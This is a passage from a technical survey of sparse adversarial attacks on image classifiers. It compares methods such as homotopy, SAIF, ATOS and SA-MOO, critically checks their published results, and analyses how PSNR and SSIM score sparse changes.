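A greedy search commits to positions before it knows how large each change will be. Several newer attacks optimise both at once. In 2020, Fan, Wu and colleagues, in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, split the change to each coordinate into a size mᵢ and a switch Gᵢ that is either 0 or 1. For a target class t, their attack looks for the sizes and switches that

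minimise Σᵢ (mᵢGᵢ)² + λ · L(x + mG, t), subject to Σᵢ Gᵢ = k and every Gᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

Here mG is the list of all the products mᵢGᵢ, L is a loss that falls as the target class becomes more probable, and λ is the weight of the loss. The switches fix the number of selected coordinates at k. Individual changes have no cap, but the first term penalizes large ones.

Gradient descent can't directly optimize switches that must be either 0 or 1, so Fan and colleagues replace that restriction with two continuous conditions. Every switch Gᵢ must lie between 0 and 1, and the squared distances of all the Gᵢ from ½ must add up to N/4, where N is the number of coordinates. Each squared distance is at most ¼, so the total reaches N/4 only if every Gᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. The attack then alternates between adjusting the sizes of the changes and adjusting the switches, holding the other fixed each time.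 One variant weights each pixel by visibility and penalizes changes more where people are more sensitive to them.

The homotopy attack by Zhu and colleagues sets a strict magnitude cap and leaves the count open:

minimise L(x + δ, t) + λ‖δ‖₀, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate.

In this formula, λ is the penalty for each changed coordinate. A homotopy method solves a series of problems that gradually turn into the one of interest. The attack starts with λ so high that no coordinates change, then lowers it in stages, starting each stage from the previous solution. The number of changed coordinates therefore grows slowly from zero until the label changes.

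Within a stage, the homotopy attack takes a gradient step, clips each proposed change to the cap and keeps every change whose gain is above a threshold proportional to λ. The gain is the same as in Croce and Hein's projection, computed for single coordinates, but their projection keeps the changes with the k largest gains.

Lowering λ slightly can add thousands of coordinates at once, so the attack also limits how many it may add per stage. If the average change is well below the cap, the attack adds new coordinates more slowly and makes larger changes to those already in use. In a test on ImageNet, removing these two controls raised the average number of coordinates from 2,889 to 16,343.

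Imtiaz and colleagues fix both limits in advance. Their attack, also called SAIF, uses a mask s and a list of changes p, and looks for the pair that

maximises L(x + sp, y), subject to Σᵢ sᵢ ≤ k, 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ 1 and |pᵢ| ≤ ε.

The loss here rises as the correct class y becomes less probable. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to find the most promising extreme solution, in which the k most useful entries of the mask are 1, the rest are 0, and every change is either ε or −ε. It then moves part of the way towards that solution. This procedure, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, needs no projection, because an average of permitted solutions is also permitted.

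But averaging masks that select different coordinates can change more than k of them, so the limit on the sum of the mask doesn't strictly limit the number of changed coordinates. Imtiaz and colleagues say they count a success only if at most k coordinates changed, but the algorithm they describe has no step that enforces this.

Imtiaz and colleagues also report some results that are hard to believe. SAIF succeeded on 91% of CIFAR-10 images with a budget of one coordinate, while CornerSearch needed a median of two whole pixels, though on a different network. They also report that the homotopy attack never succeeded on a ResNet-50, even with 2,000 coordinates and no cap on the size of each change, although it reached 100% on Inception-v3 under the same limits. It is more plausible that the ResNet-50 run failed than that the network is immune to the attack.

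Taken at face value, SAIF's results for Inception-v3 show that the number of coordinates the attack needs to change is roughly inversely proportional to the cap on each change. Fooling about 90% of photographs took 50 coordinates with no cap, 100 with a cap of 100 grey levels and 1,000 with a cap of 10. A linear classifier would show the same pattern if its most useful coordinates had similar weights.

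ATOS, the attack in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, adds two penalties to the classification loss, one for the number of changed groups and one for the largest changes. In the version that counts pixels, each pixel is a group of three coordinates and the first penalty is

Σ over all pixels of 1 − exp(−(r² + g² + b²) / 2τ²),

where r, g and b are the changes to the pixel's three channels. With τ = 0.05, changing one channel by 0.1 adds 0.86 to the penalty. Changing all three by 0.1 adds 0.998, so the second and third channels are almost free. The attack starts with a large τ, which makes the penalty smooth and easy to optimise, and then shrinks it so that the sum approaches a true count.

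The second penalty is a smooth substitute for the largest change and mainly shrinks the largest changes to individual coordinates. It doesn't set the same cap for every image, so the largest change varies between images. At the end, the attack rounds every value to one of the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. If the rounded image no longer fools the classifier, the attack starts again with more weight on the classification loss.

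Adding the second penalty made the changes smaller but required changing more pixels. For untargeted attacks that always succeeded, the number of changed pixels rose from 6 to 48 on a small CIFAR-10 network, from 98 to 739 on a ResNet152 and from 211 to 459 on ViT-s16, a vision transformer. The largest change averaged 0.03 on the CIFAR-10 network and 0.02 on the other two.

The figure for the transformer probably understates how many extra pixels are needed when the size of each change is limited, because ATOS already used more pixels than necessary without that limit. It needed 211 when changes could be any size, while two rival attacks needed only 142 and 170. The second penalty also raised the number of pixels in a targeted attack on the ResNet152, which had to make the network choose the class it rated least likely, from 396 to 1,896.

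Even so, the increase on the ResNet152 is smaller than the linear formula suggests. If the uncapped attack changed its pixels by about half the range, limiting changes to 0.02 should require about 25 times as many pixels, but it required only 7.5 times as many. The increase may be smaller because large changes affect a real network less than the formula predicts, or because the uncapped search missed sparser solutions.

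### Changes that form groups

Some attacks are designed to favor changes that lie close together, mainly to show which regions of an image a classifier depends on. Scattered changes are hard to interpret.

The grouped version of ATOS slides a square window across the image and penalises every window position that contains a change. With 4 × 4 windows that move one pixel at a time, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, a single changed pixel away from the edge lies in 16 windows. Two adjacent changed pixels cover 20 windows in total, while two that are far apart cover 32. Extending an existing patch therefore adds less to the penalty than starting a new one.

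Grouping the changes more tightly requires changing more pixels. With no control on size, the untargeted grouped attack changed 15 pixels on the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 6 for the scattered attack. It changed 666 compared with 98 on the ResNet152, and 860 compared with 211 on the transformer. With the size penalty, the grouped attack changed about twice as many pixels as the scattered one on the first two networks and almost three times as many on the transformer, and its largest changes were also slightly bigger.

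Zhu and colleagues found a similar increase in the number of changed coordinates when they adapted the homotopy attack to groups. With each change capped at 0.05, their targeted attack changed an average of 502 coordinates on CIFAR-10 and 7,711 on ImageNet, about three times as many as the ungrouped version. The ImageNet changes fell into an average of nine groups out of 423.

On ResNet152, the grouped version of ATOS still changed fewer pixels than StrAttack, an earlier attack built for grouped changes (1,342 against 9,324), and its largest change was smaller (0.026 against 0.037).

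### Which figures can be compared

The attacks differ in what they count and which networks they target, so most of the published figures can't be compared directly. In the table below, only rows with the same letter come from the same experiment. A and B are by Zhu and colleagues, C is by Imtiaz and colleagues, D comes from the ATOS experiments, E is by Croce and Hein, and F is by Modas and colleagues. E uses CIFAR-10 and the others use ImageNet photographs. The largest change is given on a scale from 0 to 1.

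| Compare | Attack | Network and goal | Largest change | Success | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Homotopy | Inception-v3, targeted | 0.049 | 100% | 2,706 coordinates |
| A | GreedyFool | Inception-v3, targeted | 0.049 | 100% | 10,837 coordinates |
| A | Factorisation | Inception-v3, targeted | 0.054 | 100% | 54,743 coordinates |
| B | Homotopy | Inception-v3, untargeted | 0.047 | 100% | 387 coordinates |
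| B | GreedyFool | Inception-v3, untargeted | 0.049 | 100% | 1,128 coordinates |
| B | Factorisation | Inception-v3, untargeted | 0.058 | 100% | 2,063 coordinates |
| C | SAIF | Inception-v3, untargeted | Up to 0.039 | 89% | Up to 1,000 coordinates |
| C | GreedyFool | Inception-v3, untargeted | Up to 0.039 | 41% | Up to 1,000 coordinates |
| C | SparseFool | Inception-v3, untargeted | Up to 0.039 | 39% | Up to 1,000 coordinates |
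| C | PGD₀ with a cap | Inception-v3, untargeted | Up to 0.039 | 11% | Up to 1,000 coordinates |
| D | ATOS | ResNet152, untargeted | 0.019 | 100% | 739 pixels |
| D | PGD₀ with a cap | ResNet152, untargeted | 0.020 | 100% | 1,497 pixels |
| D | ATOS, size not limited | ResNet152, untargeted | Not given | 100% | 98 pixels |
| D | PGD₀, size not limited | ResNet152, untargeted | Not given | 100% | 393 pixels |
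| E | σ-PGD | Small CIFAR-10 network, untargeted | Set by the σ-map | 69% | Up to 100 pixels |
| E | σ-CornerSearch | Small CIFAR-10 network, untargeted | Set by the σ-map | 41% | Up to 100 pixels |
| F | SparseFool, size not limited | Inception-v3, untargeted | Not given | 100% | 0.14% of the pixels |

Zhu and colleagues made the most even comparison. Perturbation factorisation has no built-in cap on the size of each change, so they tuned its settings until the largest change averaged close to 0.05. At that size, the homotopy attack needed to change about a quarter as many coordinates as GreedyFool in targeted attacks and about a third as many in untargeted ones. But it took 517 seconds per targeted ImageNet attack, compared with 71 for GreedyFool and 1,590 for perturbation factorisation.

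Zhu and colleagues' results for the older attacks are reasonably consistent with those of Imtiaz and colleagues where their tests overlap. Zhu and colleagues report that the targeted homotopy attack on Inception-v3 changed an average of 2,706 coordinates at a cap of 0.05. Imtiaz and colleagues found that it succeeded on 58% of photographs with at most 3,000 coordinates at the tighter cap of 0.039. This consistency makes Imtiaz and colleagues' figures for rival attacks on Inception-v3 more credible than their figures for the ResNet-50. SAIF's own high success rates still need an independent test.

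An attack that changes few coordinates can still make a large total change. In the targeted ImageNet test, the homotopy attack's changes had an average ℓ2 size of 2.13, more than twice the 0.98 of perturbation factorisation. The homotopy attack keeps the number of changed coordinates low by changing each one by nearly as much as the cap allows, about 0.04 on average.

Perturbation factorisation's very high count in the same test may also be partly an artefact. Dividing the total change by the number of changed coordinates gives an average of about half a grey level. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so saving the image would remove many of these changes and enlarge others to a full level. This rounding would probably lower the count, but it might also undo the attack. ATOS avoids this uncertainty by testing the rounded image.

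None of these comparisons requires a minimum confidence in the wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues used a margin of κ = 0 for their untargeted attacks, and the homotopy attack stops once it succeeds.

### What "imperceptible" is based on

Researchers who design these attacks often call the results imperceptible. Their evidence is usually a few example pictures they chose themselves, or a small value for the largest change. Zhu and colleagues call their cap of 0.05 an "invisible threshold", but Croce and Hein used the same cap on ImageNet and show photographs in which the changes are visible. The ATOS researchers similarly treat almost all the grouped changes as imperceptible because the largest change averaged less than 0.03 in untargeted attacks and less than 0.07 in the hardest targeted ones.

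The papers also differ on how visible changes of unlimited size are. Modas and colleagues describe SparseFool's sparsest changes as either invisible or so few that a viewer can ignore them, and find that the noise becomes noticeable as the number of changed pixels grows. Imtiaz and colleagues say that SAIF's changes stay imperceptible even when a pixel value can move across its whole range. In Croce and Hein's photograph, 20 pixels changed without a size limit are obvious. Each claim may be accurate for the images it was based on, since visibility depends on the background, the size of the image and how closely a person looks.

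Even the selected pictures don't always support the label. Imtiaz and colleagues show targeted attacks that change 0.15% of the coordinates by up to 100 grey levels, and concede that the changes are slightly noticeable in areas of even colour, such as a beige couch. The σ-map would have prevented changes in any perfectly even area of the couch, but SAIF has no rule against changing such areas.

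## Experiments that vary the limits and trace the trade-off

Most experiments on sparse attacks report success at only one or two settings of the limits, which can hide large differences between classifiers. Suppose an attack that changes 20 pixels fools each of two classifiers on 60% of images. With five pixels, it might still fool one of them on 50% of images but the other on only 5%. Plotting the success rate against the number of pixels the attack may change would show this difference.

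*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) makes the same argument by plotting a classifier's confidence against the ℓ2 size of the change. An ordinary classifier loses much of its confidence after a minimal change, while adversarially trained classifiers keep theirs as long as the change is small. Because accuracy at one size isn't enough to compare such classifiers, the paper proposes a score that covers a range of sizes.

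### Pareto fronts

With two or more limits, the best attacks form a set. Suppose three attacks fool a classifier on the same image:

| Attack | Pixels changed | Largest change | Confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.9 | 60% |
| B | 60 | 0.1 | 60% |
| C | 80 | 0.2 | 95% |

One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If only the number of changed pixels and the largest change matter, B dominates C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A changes fewer pixels and B's largest change is smaller. The attacks that no other attack dominates form the Pareto front, which here consists of A and B. If confidence matters too, C joins the front because it produces the most confident wrong answer. Leaving out a measure can therefore exclude a useful attack from the front.

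Many attacks combine their objectives into a weighted sum, as the homotopy attack does with the classification loss and the number of changed coordinates. Changing the weights gives different trade-offs, but some points on the front may never appear. Suppose the number of pixels and the size of the changes are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and three attacks score (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). All three are on the front. If the weights add up to 1, the third attack's weighted sum is always 0.6, while at least one of the others has a sum of 0.5 or less, so no choice of weights selects the third.

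Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020), in *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, avoid this problem with a black-box search called MOEA/D. It splits the task into many smaller ones, each with its own pair of weights. For each smaller task, it minimises the larger of the two weighted scores instead of their sum. With equal weights, the three attacks score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, so the balanced one is chosen. The search solves all the smaller tasks together, and tasks with similar weights share candidates.

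Suzuki and colleagues used this method to minimise the number of changed pixels and the ℓ1 size of the change while keeping the probability of the correct class below a fixed threshold. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, they obtained a front of attacks that changed from 15 to over 400 pixels. This front shows the range of choices for that photograph and a small network, but it provides little evidence about other images. The threshold limits only the probability of the correct class, so it doesn't ensure a confident wrong answer. The stopping rule of the one-pixel attack on ImageNet has the same limitation.

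### Putting a wrong answer before a small change

Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, start with three objectives: the classifier's loss, the number of changed pixels and the ℓ2 size of the change. They reduce these to two by allowing each coordinate to change by only −1, 0 or 1. If every change has size 1, the square of the ℓ2 size equals the number of changed coordinates, so reducing one also reduces the other. This equality is only approximate for real images, because a coordinate that starts at 0.5 can move by at most 0.5.

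The attack, SA-MOO, keeps two candidates at a time:

1. Choose k random pixels for each candidate, 24 on CIFAR-10 or 150 on ImageNet. Draw the change to each colour channel at random, with a 30% chance of no change.
2. Create new candidates by exchanging some pixels between the two and replacing others with new random ones.
3. Rank the old and new candidates and keep the best two.
4. Repeat until the attack has used all its queries, 1,000 on CIFAR-10 or 5,000 on ImageNet.

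A candidate that fools the classifier always ranks above one that doesn't. If both fool it, the one with the smaller ℓ2 change to the image ranks higher. If neither does, the one with the lower loss ranks higher because it is closer to fooling the classifier. The attack therefore searches for any wrong answer first and then reduces the change.

As a control, Williams and Li ran the same search with ordinary Pareto ranking, which gives the two objectives equal priority. For targeted attacks on a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, the success rate fell from over 80% to 9% or less. A likely reason is that the change to a nearly unaltered image has such a small ℓ2 size that hardly any other image dominates it, so it can take a place among the two candidates even when it is far from fooling the classifier.

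The table shows the untargeted results on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50.

| Attack | Access | Success rate | Average pixels changed | Reported ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MOO | Black-box | 97.6% | 131 | 38.9 |
| SA-MOO with ordinary Pareto ranking | Black-box | 86.3% | 134 | 68.4 |
| Sparse-RS with the new ranking | Black-box | 96.9% | 134 | 59.1 |
| Homotopy | White-box | 86.4% | 906 | 40.6 |
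| Perturbation factorisation | White-box | 92.7% | 4,734 | 47.7 |
| GreedyFool | White-box | 41.2% | 1,721 | 6.0 |

SA-MOO had the highest success rate and changed the fewest pixels, but GreedyFool made much smaller changes in total, so SA-MOO doesn't dominate it. The white-box attacks did worse here than in other tests, probably because of the small query budget. Zhu and colleagues found that the homotopy attack and GreedyFool succeeded on every image they tried, though on another network.

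It is also hard to tell how much the new ranking adds to an attack with a single objective. Sparse-RS normally uses only the loss, but Williams and Li adapted it to use their ranking as well, so the table compares two ways of searching with the same ranking.

The reported ℓ2 sizes can't be Euclidean lengths computed from pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing 150 pixels completely would give a length of at most √450, or about 21, yet SA-MOO's figure is 38.9. The figures may be squared lengths, which could still be used to compare the attacks.

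On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, SA-MOO succeeded in 84% and 77% of untargeted attacks and 44% and 39% of targeted ones, so requiring a particular wrong class roughly halved the success rate at the same budget. (Judging by the text, the caption of the results table seems to swap the two kinds of attack.)

Williams and Li's attack ends with one preferred result for each image because its ranking can order almost any two candidates, although they describe a search for trade-offs. The attack also can't trade a few large changes for many small ones, since each coordinate must stay the same or move as far as possible.

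### Sweeping the cap under a fixed ℓ1 budget

Shirian and colleagues studied this trade-off directly. They fixed the attack's ℓ1 budget and tightened the magnitude cap from 1, which is no cap, to 2/255. The ℓ1 budget was 4 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 20 for ImageNet.

After each step, the attack must project its proposed change v onto the changes that satisfy both limits. With a cap of ε and an original image x, the change to coordinate i must lie between lᵢ = max(−ε, −xᵢ) and uᵢ = min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). The nearest permitted change is

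zᵢ = clip(sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), lᵢ, uᵢ),

where clip moves a value outside the limits to the nearer limit. If clipping v alone already satisfies the ℓ1 budget, λ is 0. Otherwise, the attack raises λ until the absolute changes add up to the budget. This operation, called soft thresholding, shrinks every change by the same amount before clipping and removes changes smaller than λ.

Suppose an attack proposes changes of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to four coordinates that all have enough room to move, and the ℓ1 budget is 0.8. With no cap, λ is 0.3 and the changes become 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0. With a cap of 0.4 per coordinate, λ falls to 0.15 and the changes become 0.4, 0.35, 0.05 and 0. Both results use the whole budget, but the cap spreads it over three coordinates instead of two.

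To measure this spread, Shirian and colleagues use the effective support,

S = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂².

If m coordinates change by equal amounts, S equals m. If a few large changes account for most of the total, S is well below the number of changed coordinates. In the example, the cap raises S from 1.6 to 2.2.

An ℓ1 budget limits the total size of the changes, not the number of pixels changed. A budget of 20 allows 20 coordinates to change by 1 each, but under a cap of 4/255 per coordinate, an attack must change at least 1,275 coordinates, or 425 RGB pixels, to use the full budget. The cap sweep therefore measures how well many small changes can replace a few large ones when their total size is fixed. It doesn't show how much a cap weakens an attack limited to 50 pixels.

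Shirian and colleagues ran three white-box attacks, APGD-ℓ1, SLIDE and FMN-ℓ1, on six standard classifiers. For each of the 18 pairs of attack and classifier, they selected the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success. The table gives these caps in steps of 1/255.

| Dataset and classifier | APGD-ℓ1 | SLIDE | FMN-ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
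| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The selection rule picks the tightest cap that keeps at least 95% of an attack's success, and in every case that cap was 32/255 or less. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, the median largest change fell by 80%, and effective support rose by 177%. The 97% is partly a result of the selection rule, so it is less informative than how tight the caps are.

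In one of the clearest cases, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate of APGD-ℓ1 on the ImageNet ResNet-50 from 89.03% to 84.99% and increased effective support by 743%. The capped images were also closer to the originals, as measured by LPIPS and DISTS.

In a linear classifier, spreading a change of fixed ℓ1 size over more coordinates weakens the attack only slightly if their weights are similar. The small loss of success suggests that these networks have many coordinates that are about equally useful to an attacker, at least for small changes. But the median cap needed to keep 99% of the original success was 32/255, compared with 8/255 to keep 95%. With half the ℓ1 budget, ten of the 18 combinations needed a looser cap and the other eight needed the same one.

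SLIDE never had a tighter cap than APGD-ℓ1. At each step, SLIDE uses only the 1% of coordinates with the largest gradients, which may make it harder to spread its changes. The caps therefore partly reflect how each attack searches. They also depend on how well the attack did without a cap. On ViT-B/16, APGD-ℓ1 had a higher success rate with a cap of 4/255 than without one, but this was only 85% of its best rate, which it reached at 32/255.

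A capped attack might also make smaller changes simply because it uses less of its ℓ1 budget. To check this, Shirian and colleagues took each successful capped change and ran the uncapped attack on the same image with the same ℓ1 size. For APGD-ℓ1, the medians were:

| Classifier | Largest change, capped | Largest change, uncapped | Effective support, capped | Effective support, uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
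| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.063 | 0.306 | 90 | 37 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.016 | 0.457 | 1,770 | 215 |

The difference in shape therefore remains when the total size is the same. Effective support can't exceed the number of changed coordinates, so at least half of the capped ImageNet attacks changed 1,770 coordinates or more, which means at least 590 pixels.

The attacks keep most of their success only if they apply the cap during the search. Clipping afterwards removes part of the change without replacing it. On CIFAR-10, this lowered FMN-ℓ1's success rate by 88 percentage points, about twice the drop for APGD-ℓ1. FMN-ℓ1's drop is probably larger because it looks for the smallest successful change, so removing even a little of it can restore the correct label. APGD-ℓ1 keeps raising the classifier's loss within its budget, so the image can stay misclassified after some of the change is removed.

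### The cap sweep on adversarially trained models

Some attacks on adversarially trained models depended more on large changes. Shirian and colleagues tested APGD-ℓ1 and SLIDE with the same ℓ1 budgets and the same 95% rule.

| Dataset and training | Cap for APGD-ℓ1 | Cap for SLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 attacks | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks | 64/255 | 64/255 |
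| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | No cap | 64/255 |
| ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | No cap | 4/255 |

APGD-ℓ1 lost more than 5% of its success under every cap on the two models trained against ℓ∞ attacks. This makes sense, since such training teaches a model to resist small changes to every coordinate, and a cap allows only small changes. But both models are XCiT-S12 transformers, while the other two are convolutional networks, so the architecture may also contribute.

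SLIDE's cap of 4/255 on ImageNet is limited evidence against this, because SLIDE was a weak attack on that model. Without a cap, it succeeded on 6.0% of the 731 photographs the model had classified correctly, compared with 20.8% for APGD-ℓ1. That is only 44 photographs, so losing three would break the 95% rule. SLIDE may also have missed many attacks that use large changes.

Success rates were also low on the CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ1 attacks, at 8% to 13% without a cap. The selected caps reflect the few images that remain easy to attack and may not hold for the rest.

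### Sparsity and smoothness between ℓ1 and ℓ2

Another way to move between sparse and dense changes is to vary how the attack measures size. The ℓp size of a change is

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The ℓp size of a change is its ℓ1 size when p = 1 and its ℓ2 size when p = 2. A larger p penalises large changes more, so the attack tends to spread its changes out. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested values of p from 1 to 2 on nine classifiers and four datasets. For each p, they chose the limit at which accuracy fell to a third of its original level, so the attacks were about equally effective.

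They didn't use the number of changed pixels as their main measure of sparsity, because they consider very small changes imperceptible anyway. Instead, they used two measures of how unevenly the total change is distributed. One is the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. The other is the Hoyer measure, which depends only on effective support and the number of coordinates N:

(√N − √S) / (√N − 1).

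This measure is 1 if only one coordinate changes and 0 if all coordinates change by the same amount. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 coordinates, the median effective supports in Shirian and colleagues' matched test correspond to 0.96 without a cap and 0.89 with one, so even the capped changes are concentrated by this measure.

Duhme and colleagues measured the smoothness of each pattern of changes by comparing it with a blurred copy, a copy stripped of fine detail, and an estimate from neighbouring pixels. A closer match meant a smoother pattern.

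Smoothness rose with p up to about 1.4 and then levelled off, while sparsity fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise was usually around 1.3 for convolutional networks and 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers. To find it, Duhme and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 for each classifier and dataset, then chose the p whose lowest score was highest. This rescaling gives a measure that barely changes with p as much influence as one that changes a lot, so a different scale could favour a different p.

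Sparsity had a peak at around p = 1.3 rather than rising steadily as p approached 1, and on adversarially trained models this was its highest point. Duhme and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to a change of algorithm, since they used ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 and another attack, AFW, for every higher value. That can explain a jump between 1 and 1.01, but not the peak, because AFW produced all the results from 1.01 upwards. The peak may instead arise because AFW searches poorly near p = 1, where they found it numerically unstable.

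ℓ1-APGD also changed more pixels than AFW at p = 1.01 on most classifiers, according to the paper's pixel counts, although the paper contradicts itself once on which attack is sparser. On adversarially trained models, attacks near p = 1 had to change almost the whole image to bring accuracy down to the target. An ℓ1 limit therefore doesn't guarantee a sparse attack, even though in theory the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is often sparse.

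### Reducing the ℓ2 and ℓ0 sizes together

An attacker can also try to reduce the overall size of the change first, and then the number of changed pixels. In *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) start with a small dense change and remove the parts that the attack doesn't need. Their attack is black-box and uses only the model's predicted label.

1. Run Sign-OPT, a dense attack that looks for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest.
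2. Set randomly chosen parts of the change back to zero and check whether the image still fools the classifier. Repeat this many times and give each coordinate a score for how unimportant it seems.
3. Use binary search to find a threshold for the scores, and remove every change above it while keeping the answer wrong.

Removing part of a change can't increase its ℓ2 size, so the last step can reduce the number of changed pixels without making the ℓ2 size worse. The trade-off comes from dividing a limited number of queries between Sign-OPT and removal. With 4,000 queries in total, giving more to Sign-OPT raised the share of pixels changed, up to 100% when none were left for removal. The ℓ2 size fell until Sign-OPT had about 3,000 queries, then rose. Giving Sign-OPT about 3,000 queries was therefore better on both measures than giving it more.

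Zhou and colleagues therefore gave three-quarters of the queries to Sign-OPT. The table shows their untargeted results for larger totals.

| Dataset | Total queries | Median ℓ2 size | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 0.24 | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 0.16 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | 0.14 | 93% |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 4.76 | 71% |
| ImageNet | 30,000 | 1.25 | 86% |
| ImageNet | 160,000 | 0.32 | 90% |

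More queries made the change smaller but less sparse. Sign-OPT makes fewer unnecessary changes as its estimate improves, so fewer can be removed. The percentages may refer to coordinates, because the method removes changes one coordinate at a time.

With 4,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the full method had a slightly lower ℓ2 size than Sign-OPT alone (0.24 against 0.26) and changed a third fewer pixels. But the result is still close to a dense attack. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the method changed more than 98% of the pixels.

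### All three limits at once

No study described here traces how the number of changed pixels, the size of each change and the confidence in the wrong answer trade off together. Suzuki and colleagues come closest. They trace the trade-off between the number of pixels and the ℓ1 size of the change, with one fixed limit on the correct class's probability. Repeating their search with several limits would show how the trade-off shifts with that probability, although the ℓ1 size doesn't cap individual changes and the limit doesn't set the wrong class's confidence.

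Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, also begin with three objectives: the probability of the correct class, the number of changed pixels and the ℓ2 size of the change. They then drop the pixel count, arguing that an attack that does well on one measure of size may also do acceptably on the other. That is true of some attacks, but when Zhou and colleagues used more queries, the ℓ2 size fell while the number of changed pixels rose.

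Real networks lack a table like the one for the five-coordinate linear classifier, which gives confidence for each number of changes under two caps on the size of each change. Researchers could produce one by running fixed-budget attacks at several caps, which PGD₀ can already enforce, and recording the highest wrong-class probability. Six budgets and seven caps would take 42 runs per classifier. If a search under looser limits finds a lower probability than one under tighter limits, the higher result could be used for both.

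## Image-quality scores for sparse changes

Researchers usually use an automatic score such as PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS or DISTS to judge whether 20 strongly changed pixels damage a photograph more than 2,000 faintly changed ones. These scores were developed mainly for distortions that affect large parts of an image, such as blur, compression and noise. A sparse attack leaves almost every pixel as it was, so the scores average mostly over unchanged content.

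### PSNR and the total change

Suppose an attack turns one black pixel of a CIFAR-10 image white. Three coordinates change by 1, so the mean squared change over all 3,072 coordinates is 1/1,024 and the PSNR is 10·log₁₀(1,024), or 30.1 decibels. Changing every coordinate by 8/255, the common cap for dense attacks, gives a mean squared change of 0.00098 and a PSNR that is also about 30.1. An isolated white dot and faint noise over the whole picture therefore get the same score. The dot's position doesn't affect the score either, although a dot in a clear sky is easier to see than one in fur.

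On a 224 × 224 image, the same dot gives 47.0 decibels, about the same score as changing every coordinate by one grey level. In general, k fully changed pixels in an image of N pixels give 10·log₁₀(N/k) decibels, so the larger image's score falls to 30.1 decibels only with 49 such dots.

Because PSNR depends only on the ℓ2 size and the number of coordinates, we can estimate it for attacks whose ℓ2 size is known. The estimates below use averages that Zhu and colleagues report for ImageNet photographs of 299 × 299 pixels, with changes of at most about 0.05 per coordinate. The estimates are approximate because the PSNR of an average change isn't the average PSNR.

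| Attack | Goal | Coordinates changed | Average ℓ2 size | Approximate PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homotopy | Untargeted | 387 | 0.69 | 57.6 dB |
| GreedyFool | Untargeted | 1,128 | 0.96 | 54.6 dB |
| Homotopy | Targeted | 2,706 | 2.13 | 47.7 dB |
| Factorisation | Targeted | 54,743 | 0.98 | 54.5 dB |

In the untargeted test, the sparser attack has the higher PSNR. In the targeted test, perturbation factorisation changes 20 times as many coordinates as the homotopy attack, but its PSNR is almost 7 decibels higher because each change is tiny.

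Image size has an even larger effect on PSNR. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted homotopy attack made a smaller total change than on ImageNet, with an average ℓ2 size of 0.37, but its PSNR works out at only about 43.6. PSNR figures from different datasets therefore shouldn't be compared.

### How SSIM responds to one pixel

SSIM compares the two images window by window. If a is a window of the original and b the same window after the attack, its score is

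SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐ_b + C₂) / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂)],

where μ is a window's mean, σ² its variance and σₐ_b the covariance between the two. For values from 0 to 1, the constants are usually C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. They keep the formula stable when a window is very dark or even.

In this example, a greyscale image is scored in windows of 7 × 7 pixels, all weighted equally. One pixel turns white in a uniform grey area with value 0.5. In a window containing that pixel, the mean hardly changes, but the variance rises from 0 to 0.005 while the covariance stays at 0. The second factor falls to 0.0009 / 0.0059, so the window scores about 0.15 instead of 1.

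In a textured area with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the same change to a pixel that started at the mean raises the variance only from 0.04 to 0.045, so the window still scores 0.94. A change therefore lowers SSIM much more in an even area than in a textured one, which is also the principle behind Croce and Hein's σ-map.

Averaging then hides much of this difference, because a pixel that is not near the edge lies in only 49 of the 676 windows in a 32 × 32 image, and 49 of the 47,524 in a 224 × 224 image.

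| Position of the changed pixel | Score of a window containing it | Average, 32 × 32 image | Average, 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even grey | 0.15 | 0.939 | 0.9991 |
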